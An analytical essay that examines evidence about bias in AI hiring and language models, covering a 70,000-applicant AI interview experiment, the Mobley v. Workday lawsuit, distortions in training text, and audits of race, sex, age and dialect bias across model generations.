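The part of the argument about rerunning a program applies well to language models. An audit of human employers has to compare averages, because a recruiter who received the same CV twice under two names would notice. A model can assess the same CV once under the name Anna Keller and once under Thomas Keller, with no memory of the other assessment. An investigator can find out whether a man's name would have changed the answer in Anna's case, which no audit of recruiters can do.

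Repeating the original decision takes some care, though. A language model may answer the same question differently each time, so the investigator may have to run each version many times and compare how often each one gets a yes. The wording of the prompt can also change the answer, and developers regularly replace their models. If Keller complains six months later, the employer can reproduce the decision only if it kept the prompt and settings and can still use the same version of the model.

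The part about examining the builder's choices applies less well to a general-purpose language model. There is no list of the facts the model may consider, and its developer made thousands of choices about training text and post-training for reasons unrelated to hiring. An investigator can ask the model why it rejected Keller, but its reply is more generated text and may not match what produced the rejection.

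### An experiment with 70,000 applicants

Comparisons with human decisions are possible in real hiring. For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a recruitment firm to randomly assign 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Their preregistered plan, *The Cognitive, Behavioral, and Strategic Impacts of Voice AI* (2025), presents the experiment as a study of what happens when large language models take over human conversations. All the jobs were entry-level customer service posts in the Philippines, according to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025).

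Human recruiters made every hiring decision, using the interview and a standardised test. Compared with human interviews, AI interviews raised job offers by 12%, the number of people who started work by 18% and the number still employed after 30 days by 17%. Professional recruiters had not predicted these increases. The percentages are relative, so if 100 of every 1,000 applicants got an offer after a human interview, about 112 would after an AI interview.

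The AI interviews produced more hires, but a person who started work was about as likely to stay for 30 days as before, since the last two figures are almost the same (1.17 ÷ 1.18 is 0.99). The extra hires are still a gain in accuracy if the human interviewers had been missing suitable people. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* favours that explanation, reporting that the agents were better at drawing out information relevant to hiring. But staying for a month is a crude sign that someone is good at a job.

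eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that technical faults disrupted about 7% of the AI interviews and that recruiters took about twice as long to review notes from the AI interviews. Even so, nearly four in five applicants who had the choice picked the AI.

The experiment provides less evidence about fairness. *Do AI Interviews Actually Work?*, a blog post by the hiring-software company FactoryFix, says that applicants interviewed by AI reported significantly less gender discrimination. Applicants' impressions matter, but they don't show that equally good male and female candidates received offers at equal rates.

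The AI didn't decide anything either. In the July 2026 version of their paper, Jabarian and Henkel describe the agents as a technology for collecting information. Keller's employer could cite this experiment to support having a model interview her, but the results are little evidence for or against a model that reads her CV and answers yes or no. Employers already use AI for more than interviewing. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) write in *A Brave New World of Hiring* that algorithms now commonly assess applicants' interview answers too.

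### The same mistake at every employer

Comparing a model with recruiters one employer at a time can miss a serious harm. Suppose that ten employers rely on recruiters who wrongly reject 20% of good inspectors, and that each employer's mistakes are independent of the others'. The chance that all ten reject a given good inspector is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. Suppose that all ten then switch to the same model, which also rejects 20% of good inspectors but always the same ones. Each employer's error rate is the same as before, but one good inspector in five can't get a job with any of them.

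The real difference would be smaller, because recruiters share some prejudices, which makes their mistakes overlap, and employers using the same model may give it different prompts. But the wide variation that Kline and colleagues found, especially on sex, suggests that applicants currently benefit from being able to apply elsewhere.

Someone who judges by results can reply that a shared mistake is also easier to correct. Changing recruiters' habits at ten companies takes ten separate efforts, while the developer of a shared model can repair it once for everybody. But somebody has to notice the mistake first, which requires following individual applicants from one employer to the next and counting how many are rejected everywhere. No single employer can do this, though a company that supplies software to many of them might.

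### When the recruiter follows the model

In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, people treated racial groups equally until they saw biased recommendations. Judged by results, biased recommendations were therefore worse than none, even though a person made the final choice. The experiment gives little support to the claim, which many employers would make, that a model's own gap doesn't matter when a recruiter has the final say.

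This finding is compatible with the third position if the employer compares the recruiters' final choices with and without the model, rather than testing the model alone.

A tendency to follow advice could also reduce bias. If recruiters who favour men by five points adopted the answers of a model that favours men by three, the gap would shrink. Wilson and colleagues couldn't test this, because their participants' choices showed no racial gap to begin with.

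The employer can also change what the recruiter sees. In Jabarian and Henkel's experiment, the recruiters received an interview to evaluate. They spent longer on it, which suggests that they weren't simply approving a machine's decision.

### Results that nobody records or shares

All of these comparisons require a record of what happened to the applicants. An employer learns how well Keller inspects sluices only if it hires her, and it may never ask applicants their age or race. An employer that does keep such records may prefer not to look at them. Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, advises employers to check their hiring outcomes for each protected group, but admits that the check may reveal problems.

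New York City's Local Law 144 has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that penalties run up to $1,500 a day for each violation, but that the state comptroller criticized the law's enforcement in a December 2025 audit.

Without reliable records, rejected applicants have to prove in court what a model's results were. The best-known American attempt is *Mobley v. Workday*, which Derek Mobley filed in February 2023.

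### Mobley's claims against Workday

Workday sells software that companies use to collect and screen job applications. Its customers reportedly include two-thirds of the 500 largest American companies. According to Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026), in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*, the people suing Workday say that employers received more than 356 million applications through its recruiting software in 2024 and made more than 27 million job offers.

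Mobley is a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Another was for a job whose requirements, he says, matched the contract work he was already doing for the same company. His CV lists his 1995 graduation from Morehouse, a historically Black college. He argues that software could infer his race and age from this, and that Workday's tools learned from biased data.

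Mobley accused Workday of disparate treatment and disparate impact. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) dismissed the treatment claims. Judge Rita Lin found nothing in the complaint to suggest that Workday intended its tools to discriminate, and awareness of an unequal effect is not enough. She allowed the impact claims to continue. To win, Mobley will have to identify a specific practice and show that it causes a significant disadvantage to a protected group. To survive the motion to dismiss, he only had to make this plausible.

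Workday had argued that the discrimination laws Mobley relied on didn't cover it, because it is a software company and not his employer. But those laws define "employer" to include an employer's agent, and Lin ruled that a supplier can be an agent if employers delegate to it a task that is traditionally theirs, such as rejecting applicants. She contrasted Workday's tools, which Mobley alleges take part in deciding whom to hire, with a spreadsheet. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and remove everyone over forty, the spreadsheet's maker isn't responsible, because the spreadsheet plays no part in the decision.

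Lin's other example shows what could happen without this rule. A supplier secretly designs its tool to reject every graduate of historically Black colleges. The employers who use it don't know this, so they don't intend to discriminate. If the law doesn't cover the supplier either, nobody is liable for intentional discrimination.

Neither this order nor Lin's main order of 2025 describes the disputed tools as language models. The later one, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), describes a feature called Candidate Skills Match, which uses AI to extract skills from a job posting and a CV and rates the match as strong, good, fair or low. The case is therefore useful for understanding how to prove the results of hiring software in general, but it isn't evidence about how language models treat applicants.

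### From one applicant to 15,000

In May 2025, Lin let Mobley invite others to join his age claim. The group, called a collective, covers people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday since September 2020 and whom its AI did not recommend. Workday objected that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in that period, so hundreds of millions of people might respond. Lin answered that the scale of the alleged discrimination was no reason to keep people from hearing about the case.

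She also held that applicants who want the court to stop the practice needn't prove they would have got a job, because their injury is having to compete on unequal terms. By that reasoning, a biased model could wrong Keller even if a fair one would also have turned her down. A count of wrong decisions would leave out that harm.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, supported Mobley earlier in the case, but the plaintiffs have since lost that support. In April 2025 President Trump ordered the commission and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reports.

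Two of the 2026 rulings decided which claims could continue, which did not require Lin to decide whether the tools discriminate. On March 6, she confirmed that job applicants, not only employees, can sue over a practice's disparate impact on older people. On June 22, she let claims under California law proceed. She rejected Workday's argument that it could be liable under that law only if its customers were, ruling that it could be liable for its own conduct, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. She dismissed a new claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiff had no permission to add it.

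### Looking for the results in court

A ruling of May 29, 2026 bears more directly on whether anyone can judge Workday's tools by their results. Workday had tested the tools for bias, and the plaintiffs asked for the data. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the tests to give legal advice, which brought the testing under attorney-client privilege. She also held that mentioning the testing in a published fact sheet did not oblige Workday to reveal the data. PYMNTS, summarising an article by lawyers at Norton Rose Fulbright, reports that Workday did have to hand over the historical data underlying its audits.

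The plaintiffs also wanted the records of people who had applied to Workday's customers. Beeler ruled that Workday didn't control those records, because it had no right to obtain them from its customers on demand. Some of those customers had told the plaintiffs to get the records from Workday. Beeler did order Workday to produce documents about its own workforce that federal agencies require, since it hires with the same tools.

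Maatman, Brown and Underwood conclude in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that companies should have their lawyers direct bias testing so that it stays privileged. This is sensible for a company that fears being sued, but if most companies do it, outsiders won't be able to see the evidence that the third position depends on.

In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to let them represent nationwide classes of applicants. On November 10 Workday filed an opposition and a separate request that Lin break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) sets out Workday's arguments. Workday says that its customers made the decisions, that they choose which features to switch on, and that for most members of the collective there is no evidence that its AI ever scored them. It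 also says that the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on causation and didn't analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages.

Workday also argues from results that its software can hardly have harmed people if they fared the same with and without it. The plaintiffs' own statements describe rejection or silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature, and from nearly 500 that had not. But people who join such a lawsuit are likely to have been rejected by nearly every employer, so their experiences would look much the same whether or not the software was biased.

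A better test would include all applicants and measure the gap in success rates between older and younger people, both at employers that used a feature and at employers that didn't. The difference between the two gaps would estimate the feature's effect, though employers that switch it on may also differ from the others in other ways. Calculating either gap requires applicants' ages.

Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027, more than four years after Mobley sued. No court has decided whether Workday's tools discriminated against anyone. Jabarian and Henkel could measure the effect of AI interviews because they assigned applicants at random and recorded the outcomes from the start. An employer could do much the same by using a model for a random half of its vacancies and keeping applicants' age, race and sex in a separate file that neither the model nor the recruiters can see.

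## Where the written record departs from the world

Few employers have the records they would need to check a model's judgments against what happened. Those who trust the model anyway usually assume that its training text, written by millions of people, gives a fair picture of the world, which it does for some facts.

### Occupations in word vectors

The best-known evidence comes from word vectors, a simpler technology than today's language models. A word vector is a list of numbers, about 300 of them here, that reflects which other words a word tends to appear near. Words that appear near similar words get similar lists. In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017) tested whether vectors that another team had computed from 840 billion words of Common Crawl held information about who does which job.

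They used 50 occupations with one-word names, including nurse, plumber, librarian and, as it happens, inspector. For each one they measured how similar its vector was to those of eight female words, such as "she" and "daughter", and eight male ones:

**association with women = (average similarity to the female words − average similarity to the male words) ÷ standard deviation of all 16 similarities**

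They then compared these scores with the percentage of women in each occupation in 2015 American labour statistics. The correlation was 0.90, on a scale where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. For first names that both men and women use, the correlation with 1990 census figures was 0.84. Nobody had built the vectors to predict either set of figures.

Ordinary text therefore contains much accurate information about who does which jobs. But a high correlation doesn't mean the numbers are right. Suppose women make up 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of four occupations, and the text implies 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. The correlation is 1, yet every figure implied by the text is half the true one. The test was also coarser than the labour statistics. The vectors covered only single words, so Caliskan and colleagues shortened "chemical engineer" to "engineer" and left out occupations they couldn't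 shorten to a single word.

The same vectors placed White-sounding names closer to pleasant words than Black-sounding names. The effect size was 1.41, where 0.8 counts as large, and was nearly as big as the effect for flowers compared with insects (1.50). One technique, applied to one collection of text, had recovered both a fact about nurses and a prejudice about names, and nothing in the vectors distinguishes the fact from the prejudice.

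### Four sources of distortion

People seldom write down what everybody knows. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, Gordon and Van Durme (2013) call the mismatch between how often things happen and how often people write about them "reporting bias". In about a trillion words of web text from around 2006, "murdered" appears almost four times as often as "breathed", and "was late" appears 15 times as often as "was on time". The text also mentions plane crashes more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes, although the United States had 83 plane crashes and 101,474 motorcycle crashes in 2006.

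Reporting bias can make a group look either larger or smaller than it is. If everyone assumes that sluice inspectors are men, writers may mention an inspector's sex only when she is a woman, and the text will then overstate the number of women. Leaving people out of the record can also distort it. Gordon and Van Durme repeat a story that Cyc, a long-running project to give a computer common sense, once contained the conclusion that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because its records included only famous people from that time.

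Language models partly make up for what people leave unsaid. Shwartz and Choi, in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, found that the models they tested judged the plausibility of common but rarely mentioned events better than plain counts of the text did. But the models also overestimated very rare events, by even more than the text overrepresents them. This is compatible with Goldberg's remark that models produce rare things too seldom, because he was talking about things that are rare in the text, whereas an event such as a murder is rare in the world but common in the text.

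The written record also over-represents the groups that write the most, such as men on Reddit and Wikipedia, and those that others write about the most. Caliskan and colleagues dropped some Black-sounding names from their experiment because the names were too rare even in 840 billion words, and removed an equal number of White-sounding names at random. An imbalance among writers probably distorts some claims more than others. A man can report correctly how many inspectors are women, but he is less likely to know what the job is like for them, just as sighted writers often get the experience of blind people wrong.

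Old text remains in the collection after the facts have changed. Gordon and Van Durme note that the web was full of statements calling George Bush president after Barack Obama had taken office. They also used a program that gathers general claims from books, news, blogs and Wikipedia. It found 327 instances of the claim that the Earth may revolve around the Sun and 126 of the claim that the Sun may revolve around the Earth. A long-discredited claim can thus still turn up in more than a quarter of the relevant passages. Some of the 126 probably came from fiction, or were counted because the program misread sentences that denied the claim, so the count doesn't measure how much outdated astronomy is in the text.

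When a fact changes gradually, text written over many years reflects an average of its past values. Suppose women were 10% of sluice inspectors in 1995 and are 40% now, and that half the text dates from each period. If the text was accurate when people wrote it, the combined figure is 25%. That must have been true in some year in between, but it isn't true now.

Finally, a model can amplify a pattern in its data, as Goldberg conceded. *Men Also Like Shopping* (2017) demonstrated this in programs that predict several connected things at once, and proposed reducing it by constraining the program's answers as a whole instead of one by one. A simpler case shows how exaggeration can increase accuracy. If 80 of 100 examples show a man and the rest show a woman, a program that always guesses "man" is right 80% of the time, although it mislabels every woman. A program that guesses "man" for a random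 80% of cases and "woman" for the rest is right only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²).

Large language models can also exaggerate differences between the sexes. *Evaluation and Bias Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) had seven models write health records for invented patients with 20 diseases, and the larger models often made the patients with a given disease overwhelmingly male or overwhelmingly female. There was no such simple pattern for race. The study compared the invented patients with real ones rather than with the training text, so it didn't strictly measure amplification. Some of the exaggeration may already have been in the text.

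### How old women and men look online

People have long argued about whether common stereotypes are roughly accurate, partly because many are hard to check. Stereotypes about age are an exception because official statistics record people's ages. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, used these statistics to compare online content with the American workforce.

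Researchers examined more than 1.3 million images and thousands of videos from Google, Wikipedia, the film database IMDb, Flickr and YouTube. For the largest set, they searched Google for 3,495 kinds of people, from doctors to neighbours, and had three people judge the sex and age group of each face. The women looked younger than the men. Because the judges might have misjudged women's ages, the researchers also used photographs of celebrities whose birth dates were public. Among these celebrities, the women were on average 6.5 years younger than the men on IMDb, 5.4 years younger in Google's images and 3.3 years younger on Wikipedia.

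Official figures show no systematic age difference between women and men at work, and occupations with more women don't have younger workers. Across 594 occupations in 2023, the correlation between the share of women and the median age was −0.05, too small to distinguish from zero. In sales, services and production, women were the older group every year from 2019 to 2023, but they were the younger group in Google's pictures of people in those industries.

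This last comparison is rough because the government publishes men's and women's ages separately only for five broad industries, not for each occupation. Film companies may prefer younger women, in which case the celebrity photographs on IMDb would accurately show who appears in films but would be misleading about the workforce as a whole.

The pattern appears in language models as well as in pictures. In GPT-2's representation of the same 3,495 kinds of people, those more closely associated with men were also more closely associated with old age, with a correlation of 0.87. Guilbeault and colleagues found the same tendency in eight other models, including GPT-4. These are associations between words, so they don't measure an age gap in years.

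What people see online can affect what they believe. In an experiment with 459 Americans, some participants searched Google for pictures of occupations and then estimated the average age of people in each one. Those who picked a picture of a woman gave an estimate 5.5 years lower than those who picked a picture of a man for the same occupation. Compared with participants who searched for things like apples and guitars, pictures of women lowered the estimate by 1.75 years and pictures of men raised it by 0.64 years. Participants who hadn't seen the occupation pictures also tended to name a lower ideal hiring age for occupations they associated with women.

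### The CVs ChatGPT wrote

In June 2024, Guilbeault and colleagues had ChatGPT, running on the small model GPT-4o mini, write nearly 40,000 CVs for 54 occupations. For most of the CVs, the researchers supplied the applicant's name, using 16 women's names and 16 men's names matched as closely as possible in popularity, ethnicity and the age they suggest. Applicants with women's names were on average 1.6 years younger than those with men's names, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.9 years less experience. When ChatGPT generated the applicant's name and sex itself, the men were again older, by 1.3 years.

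In the second half of the test, ChatGPT scored each CV from 1 to 100. Older applicants scored higher than young ones, and older men scored highest. Among young applicants, women scored higher than men.

The effect on scores was small. Each additional year of age added about 0.04 points more to a man's score than to a woman's, or 1.2 points over 30 years. A difference of that size matters only to applicants close to a cutoff. Unlike in a correspondence audit, the CVs also differed in more than the name. ChatGPT had given the men more experience when it wrote the CVs, and it may have scored them higher for that experience.

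A model reading Anna Keller's CV couldn't present her as 1.6 years younger than she is, because she would supply her own dates. An employer is more likely to run into this error when it asks a model to invent something, such as a profile of the ideal inspector to compare applicants with.

### Patients in model-written cases

Medicine has good statistics on who gets which disease, so researchers can compare them with the patients a model invents. Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*, made this comparison for GPT-4. Docking, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, repeated the test on two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3-mini and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which write out their working before they answer. Each model wrote 1,000 cases for each of 18 conditions, 36,000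 cases in all.

The error is a group's share of the invented patients with a condition minus its share of real American patients with that condition. If 60% of the invented HIV patients are Black and 40% of the real ones are, the error is 20 points. The table shows the number of conditions in which at least one group was off by more than 20 points.

| Model | Race off by more than 20 points | Sex off by more than 20 points | Median overstatement of Black patients |
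|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 12 of 18 | 12 of 18 | 15 points |
| o3-mini | 14 of 18 | 10 of 18 | 44 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16 of 18 | 12 of 18 | 31 points |

The reasoning models did worse than GPT-4 on race and about the same on sex. The GPT-4 figures come from the earlier study, so the comparison isn't exact, but Docking and colleagues told their models that the patients were American, which should have made the task easier. Both reasoning models date from early 2025, and the results may not hold for later models.

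Docking and colleagues suggest that the models may be writing typical cases when the researchers want representative ones. If 60% of the people with a disease are women, the most typical patient is a woman. A teacher who needs one case can reasonably write about her, but someone who writes 1,000 cases this way will leave out all the men. The results for sex fit this explanation, since the models consistently exaggerated the actual majority. 20 samples of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning also fit it, since they justified the choice of patient with phrases such as "more prevalent in" and gave no figures.

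In *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women's cardiovascular symptoms*, Krieger, Hameed and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 and GPT-4o each write 15,000 cases covering 15 heart and circulation conditions. In GPT-4's cases, 90% of the patients with heart failure and 88% of those with high blood pressure were men. About half of actual patients are men, so GPT-4 was not exaggerating a real majority. Krieger and colleagues point to medical literature, in which women have long been underrepresented. If that is the cause, GPT-4 was reproducing a pattern from older texts that doctors now know to be wrong. They didn't examine the training text, so this explanation remains a guess.

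GPT-4o was more accurate than GPT-4. It overstated the share of men in 11 of the 15 conditions, by an average of 19 points, while GPT-4 did so in 14 conditions, by an average of 30 points. In the other four conditions, GPT-4o overstated the share of women by 17 points. In China, *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* (2025) reports that one model also overstated the share of men with high blood pressure, with 79.2% of its patients male, compared with 42.4% in national data.

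These tests can measure a model's accuracy on particular quantities. Although nobody can say whether a single invented patient is accurate, anyone with the official figures can check whether 1,000 of them match those figures as a group. The legal argument that Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF made to the FTC is therefore too pessimistic about such quantities. They said that individual facts in a model's answer can be right or wrong, but that there is no clear way to call the model's behaviour as a whole accurate.

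### Questions that combine several facts

Important decisions usually depend on more than one trait. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović et al., 2025) gives the example of a 45-year-old woman who doesn't smoke, is somewhat overweight and wants to know how likely she is to have diabetes. The overall rate of diabetes appears many times on the web, but the rate for people like her may never appear. The number of rates needed grows quickly as traits are added. Two sexes, six age groups, four weight classes and two smoking statuses make 96 combinations, and adding five income groups makes 480.

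Plečko and colleagues built a test from ten large American datasets on subjects including health, work, education, spending and crime. They wanted to check the suggestion by Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, that humanity had found a universal way to approximate distributions. One of their questions is whether a person aged 16 has ever used marijuana. If a model's internal numbers are public, they read the probability it gives to "yes". Otherwise they repeat the question and count the answers. They report that models did poorly overall.

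Counting answers can understate how much a model has learned, since GPT-4o came closer to real surveys when Jang and colleagues asked it for percentages. Even so, the result is a reason for caution about the correlation of 0.90. Caliskan and colleagues tested one trait in 50 common occupations and needed only the relative positions of those occupations to be right. An employer who asks whether someone with Keller's training, experience and career break will do well is asking a harder question.

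### Three claims that look alike

When a model writes that most sluice inspectors are men, it might be supporting any of three claims. Each needs different evidence.

| Claim | For the sluice inspectors | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The text says this | 80% of the passages that reveal an inspector's sex are about men | A count in the training text |
| Most people believe this | Most adults think that men are the majority | A survey of a representative sample |
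| This is so | 60% of inspectors are men | A count of the inspectors |

All three claims in this example agree on which sex is in the majority, but someone who needs the number can't ignore the large gap between 80% and 60%. For ages at work, even the direction is wrong in some industries. The pictures show men as older than women, and people who see the pictures come to expect this, but the official figures show that the women are older.

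A language model may be unable to show users what kind of claim it is making. In a 2024 paper quoted at length in Language Log's *Stochastic parrots extended*, the linguist Philip Resnik lists three true statements about nurses: they work in health care, they are likely to wear blue at work, and they are likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion. The first is part of what the word "nurse" means. The other two happen to be true, and Resnik thinks it would often be wrong to act on the last. He argues that a model learns all three from which words appear together, and so has no basis for distinguishing them. By the same reasoning, it couldn't distinguish a fact from a popular belief.

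A commenter on the post concluded that a model's output reflects how many nurses or surgeons people *think* are at a party, not how many there are. Evidence from word vectors suggests that this isn't a general rule, since the associations closely followed the real share of women.

Resnik's argument also overlooks how people introduce claims in writing. The claims that follow "according to the labour statistics" tend to differ from those that follow "most people assume". A model that predicts text well has to learn that difference, so it can give three different answers to three carefully worded questions.

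The wording of an answer doesn't prove where the answer came from. DeepSeek-R1's phrase "more prevalent in" makes a claim about the world, but the model got the racial mix of patients badly wrong in 16 of 18 conditions. A model also can't look up what its training text says unless someone gives it a searchable copy. Without one, its statements about the text are generated estimates too, because training leaves no index of the documents.

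It is safest to treat the model's label as a hint about where to look. If the model gives a figure for women among nurses and names the official table, the user can check the figure there. If it describes what most people believe, the user can look for a survey. No table gives the chance that someone with Anna Keller's particular history will inspect sluices well, so an employer that gets such a figure from a model can check it only against the inspectors it has already hired.

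## Whether biased text leads to biased decisions

Errors in the written record affect Anna Keller only if they change what a model decides about her. The second premise of the case for waiting is that faults in training text can lead a model to treat some groups worse in consequential decisions. Researchers have audited dozens of models since 2023 to test this. Many models treat groups differently, but often not in the direction that prejudiced text would suggest.

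### Race stated and race implied

In 2023, Alex Tamkin and colleagues tested 70 kinds of high-stakes decision, such as hiring and lending, while varying the race and sex of the person concerned. Vohra and Ravikiran report that this audit found favouritism towards women and minorities. Karvonen and Marks (2025) report in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* that a plain instruction not to let demographic characteristics influence the decision was enough to counter this favouritism.

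A year later, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) found strong prejudice in language models without mentioning race to them. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, they gave 12 models texts in African American English and in standard American English, often with the same meaning, and had the models describe the writers. In one pair, bad dreams "be feelin too real" in the first version and "feel too real" in the second. The five adjectives GPT-4 most strongly associated with African Americans as a group were passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic and brilliant. For people who wrote in the dialect, they were suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude and ignorant. The models' view of the dialect's speakers was more negative than any of the stereotypes of African Americans that psychologists have recorded among Americans since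 1933.

The prejudice affected decisions. The models matched speakers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs and convicted them more often in hypothetical trials. When a murder defendant's statement was in the dialect, the models chose the death penalty in 27.7% of cases, compared with 22.8% for standard English. Training with human feedback made the models write more favorably about African Americans but left the dialect prejudice in place.

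These two results are compatible. Post-training may change how a model responds when someone's race is obvious without changing how it responds to the way they write. It may even worsen bias against the dialect. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites evidence that reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during post-training, often score standard English higher than the dialect.

Three models from 2024 still showed the dialect prejudice. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026), the models rated 2,019 pairs of tweets on 12 traits. The tweets in each pair had the same meaning, but the models rated those in African American English as less intelligent, less polite and more aggressive. The differences grew when a model saw both tweets at once. The models were only rating tweets, though, not deciding anyone's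 case. Most CVs contain little dialect, so the danger is probably greater where a model reads a patient's messages or an interview transcript.

### A gap that changed direction

Audits that use names have produced a different pattern. Gao and colleagues gave their 24,024 pairs of applications to each of 14 models, which eight companies released between May 2023 and April 2026. In the table, a positive gap means that the model favoured White-sounding names.

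| Model | Gap (points) | Larger than chance would explain? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | Yes |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | No |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.16 | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | Doubtful |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −0.40 | Doubtful |
| GPT-4o mini | −0.61 | Yes |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | Yes |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.70 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | Yes |
| Qwen3.5 397B | −1.04 | Yes |
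| GLM-5.1 | −1.60 | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −3.01 | Yes |

The other two, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-oss-120b, showed no clear gap. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, accepted only the candidate with the White-sounding name in 953 pairs and only the one with the Black-sounding name in 443. Its gap was about as large as the one Kline and colleagues found among big American employers. No later model clearly favoured White-sounding names.

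The results for sex were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points. Ten of the 12 other models in that test favoured women, by up to 5.80 points (Claude 3 Haiku), and two showed no gap. The three-point advantage for men in the invented audit of sluice inspectors would therefore be unusual today.

A small gap can hide many changed decisions. Llama 3.1 8B gave different answers to the two versions in 3,643 pairs, or 15%. Roughly 2,180 of those differences favoured the Black-sounding name and 1,460 the White-sounding one, so most of them cancelled out in the overall gap. Gao and colleagues had set the models to always give their most probable answer, which removes most but not all of the randomness. An applicant who would have got an interview under another name still loses out, even if someone else gains from the same instability.

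The claim that bias reversed between generations of models rests on a single model from 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo. That model may not have been typical of its time, since Tamkin and colleagues' audit from the same year found favouritism towards minorities. Gao and colleagues also used one prompt throughout and indicated race only through names.

They suggest that pretraining text gave the models a preference for White-sounding names, that post-training then pushed them too far the other way, and that better post-training has since brought some of them close to neutral. They tested no model before post-training, so this is a hypothesis. GPT-3.5-turbo had itself been post-trained with human feedback, so if post-training explains the reversal, developers must have changed how they did it.

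### Before and after post-training

Two other studies from 2026 ran the missing test. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, had each of 29 models make 70,800 choices between two candidates, covering 177 occupations. Every CV stated the candidate's race, sex and whether they had a disability. The two candidates also had different qualifications, so the researchers estimated the effect of each trait with a statistical model:

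**log odds of choosing A over B = effect of group + effect of differences in qualifications**

If the qualifications are equal and the group effect is β, the model chooses the candidate from that group in 1 ÷ (1 + e^−β) of cases. For ten post-trained models the researchers could also test the version that had only been pretrained. Converted in this way, their estimates for those ten pairs are:

| Choice between equally qualified candidates | Pretrained only | Post-trained |
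|---|---|---|
| Woman chosen over man | 50.6% | 53.2% |
| Black candidate chosen over White | 50.5% | 52.4% |
| Disabled candidate chosen over non-disabled | 49.1% | 47.8% |

The pretrained models already leaned very slightly towards women and Black candidates, which Gao and colleagues' hypothesis does not predict. But these models barely responded to the qualifications either. A model that chooses almost at random cannot discriminate much, so the small gaps between groups do not show that its training text was harmless.

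The models learned to do the task in post-training. It made the effect of each qualification between 3.4 and 4.5 times as large, while the advantages for women and Black candidates became about five times as large and the disability penalty 2.5 times as large. Much of the amplification in the paper's title is therefore the models beginning to respond to the CV at all. The disability penalty shrank relative to the effect of qualifications. The researchers suspect that disabled candidates did worse than the other two groups partly because post-training examples discuss disability less often.

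Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, found that two pretrained models did behave as Gao and colleagues would expect. They compared ten models before and after post-training, using names to suggest race and sex. Before post-training, Google's Gemma 3 was 7.1 points less likely to choose a candidate with a Black-sounding name, and IBM's Granite 4 was 6.5 points less likely. Afterwards, Gemma 3 was 0.2 points less likely and Granite 4 was 1.0 point more likely. In the other eight models, post-training made almost no difference to the average race gap. These results do not contradict those of Wang, Shen and Thaler, whose ten pairs were all Llama, Qwen or Olmo models. Post-training can remove a gap left by pretraining, but many models had little gap to begin with.

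Post-training made age bias worse, lowering the chance that a model would choose an older candidate by an average of 3.6 percentage points. The chance fell in eight of the ten model families. Granite 4 went from no age gap to a ten-point gap against older candidates. Olmo was the only family that the researchers could follow through the stages of post-training. Its age bias came from training on example answers, the stage that also most improved its ability to match candidates with jobs.

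Part of this penalty may come from the model marking down what looks like a slow career, rather than from prejudice about age. The researchers signalled age by changing only the graduation year, so the older candidate had the same career record as the younger one despite having had more time to build it. Penalising a slow career would still harm someone who had taken years off to raise children.

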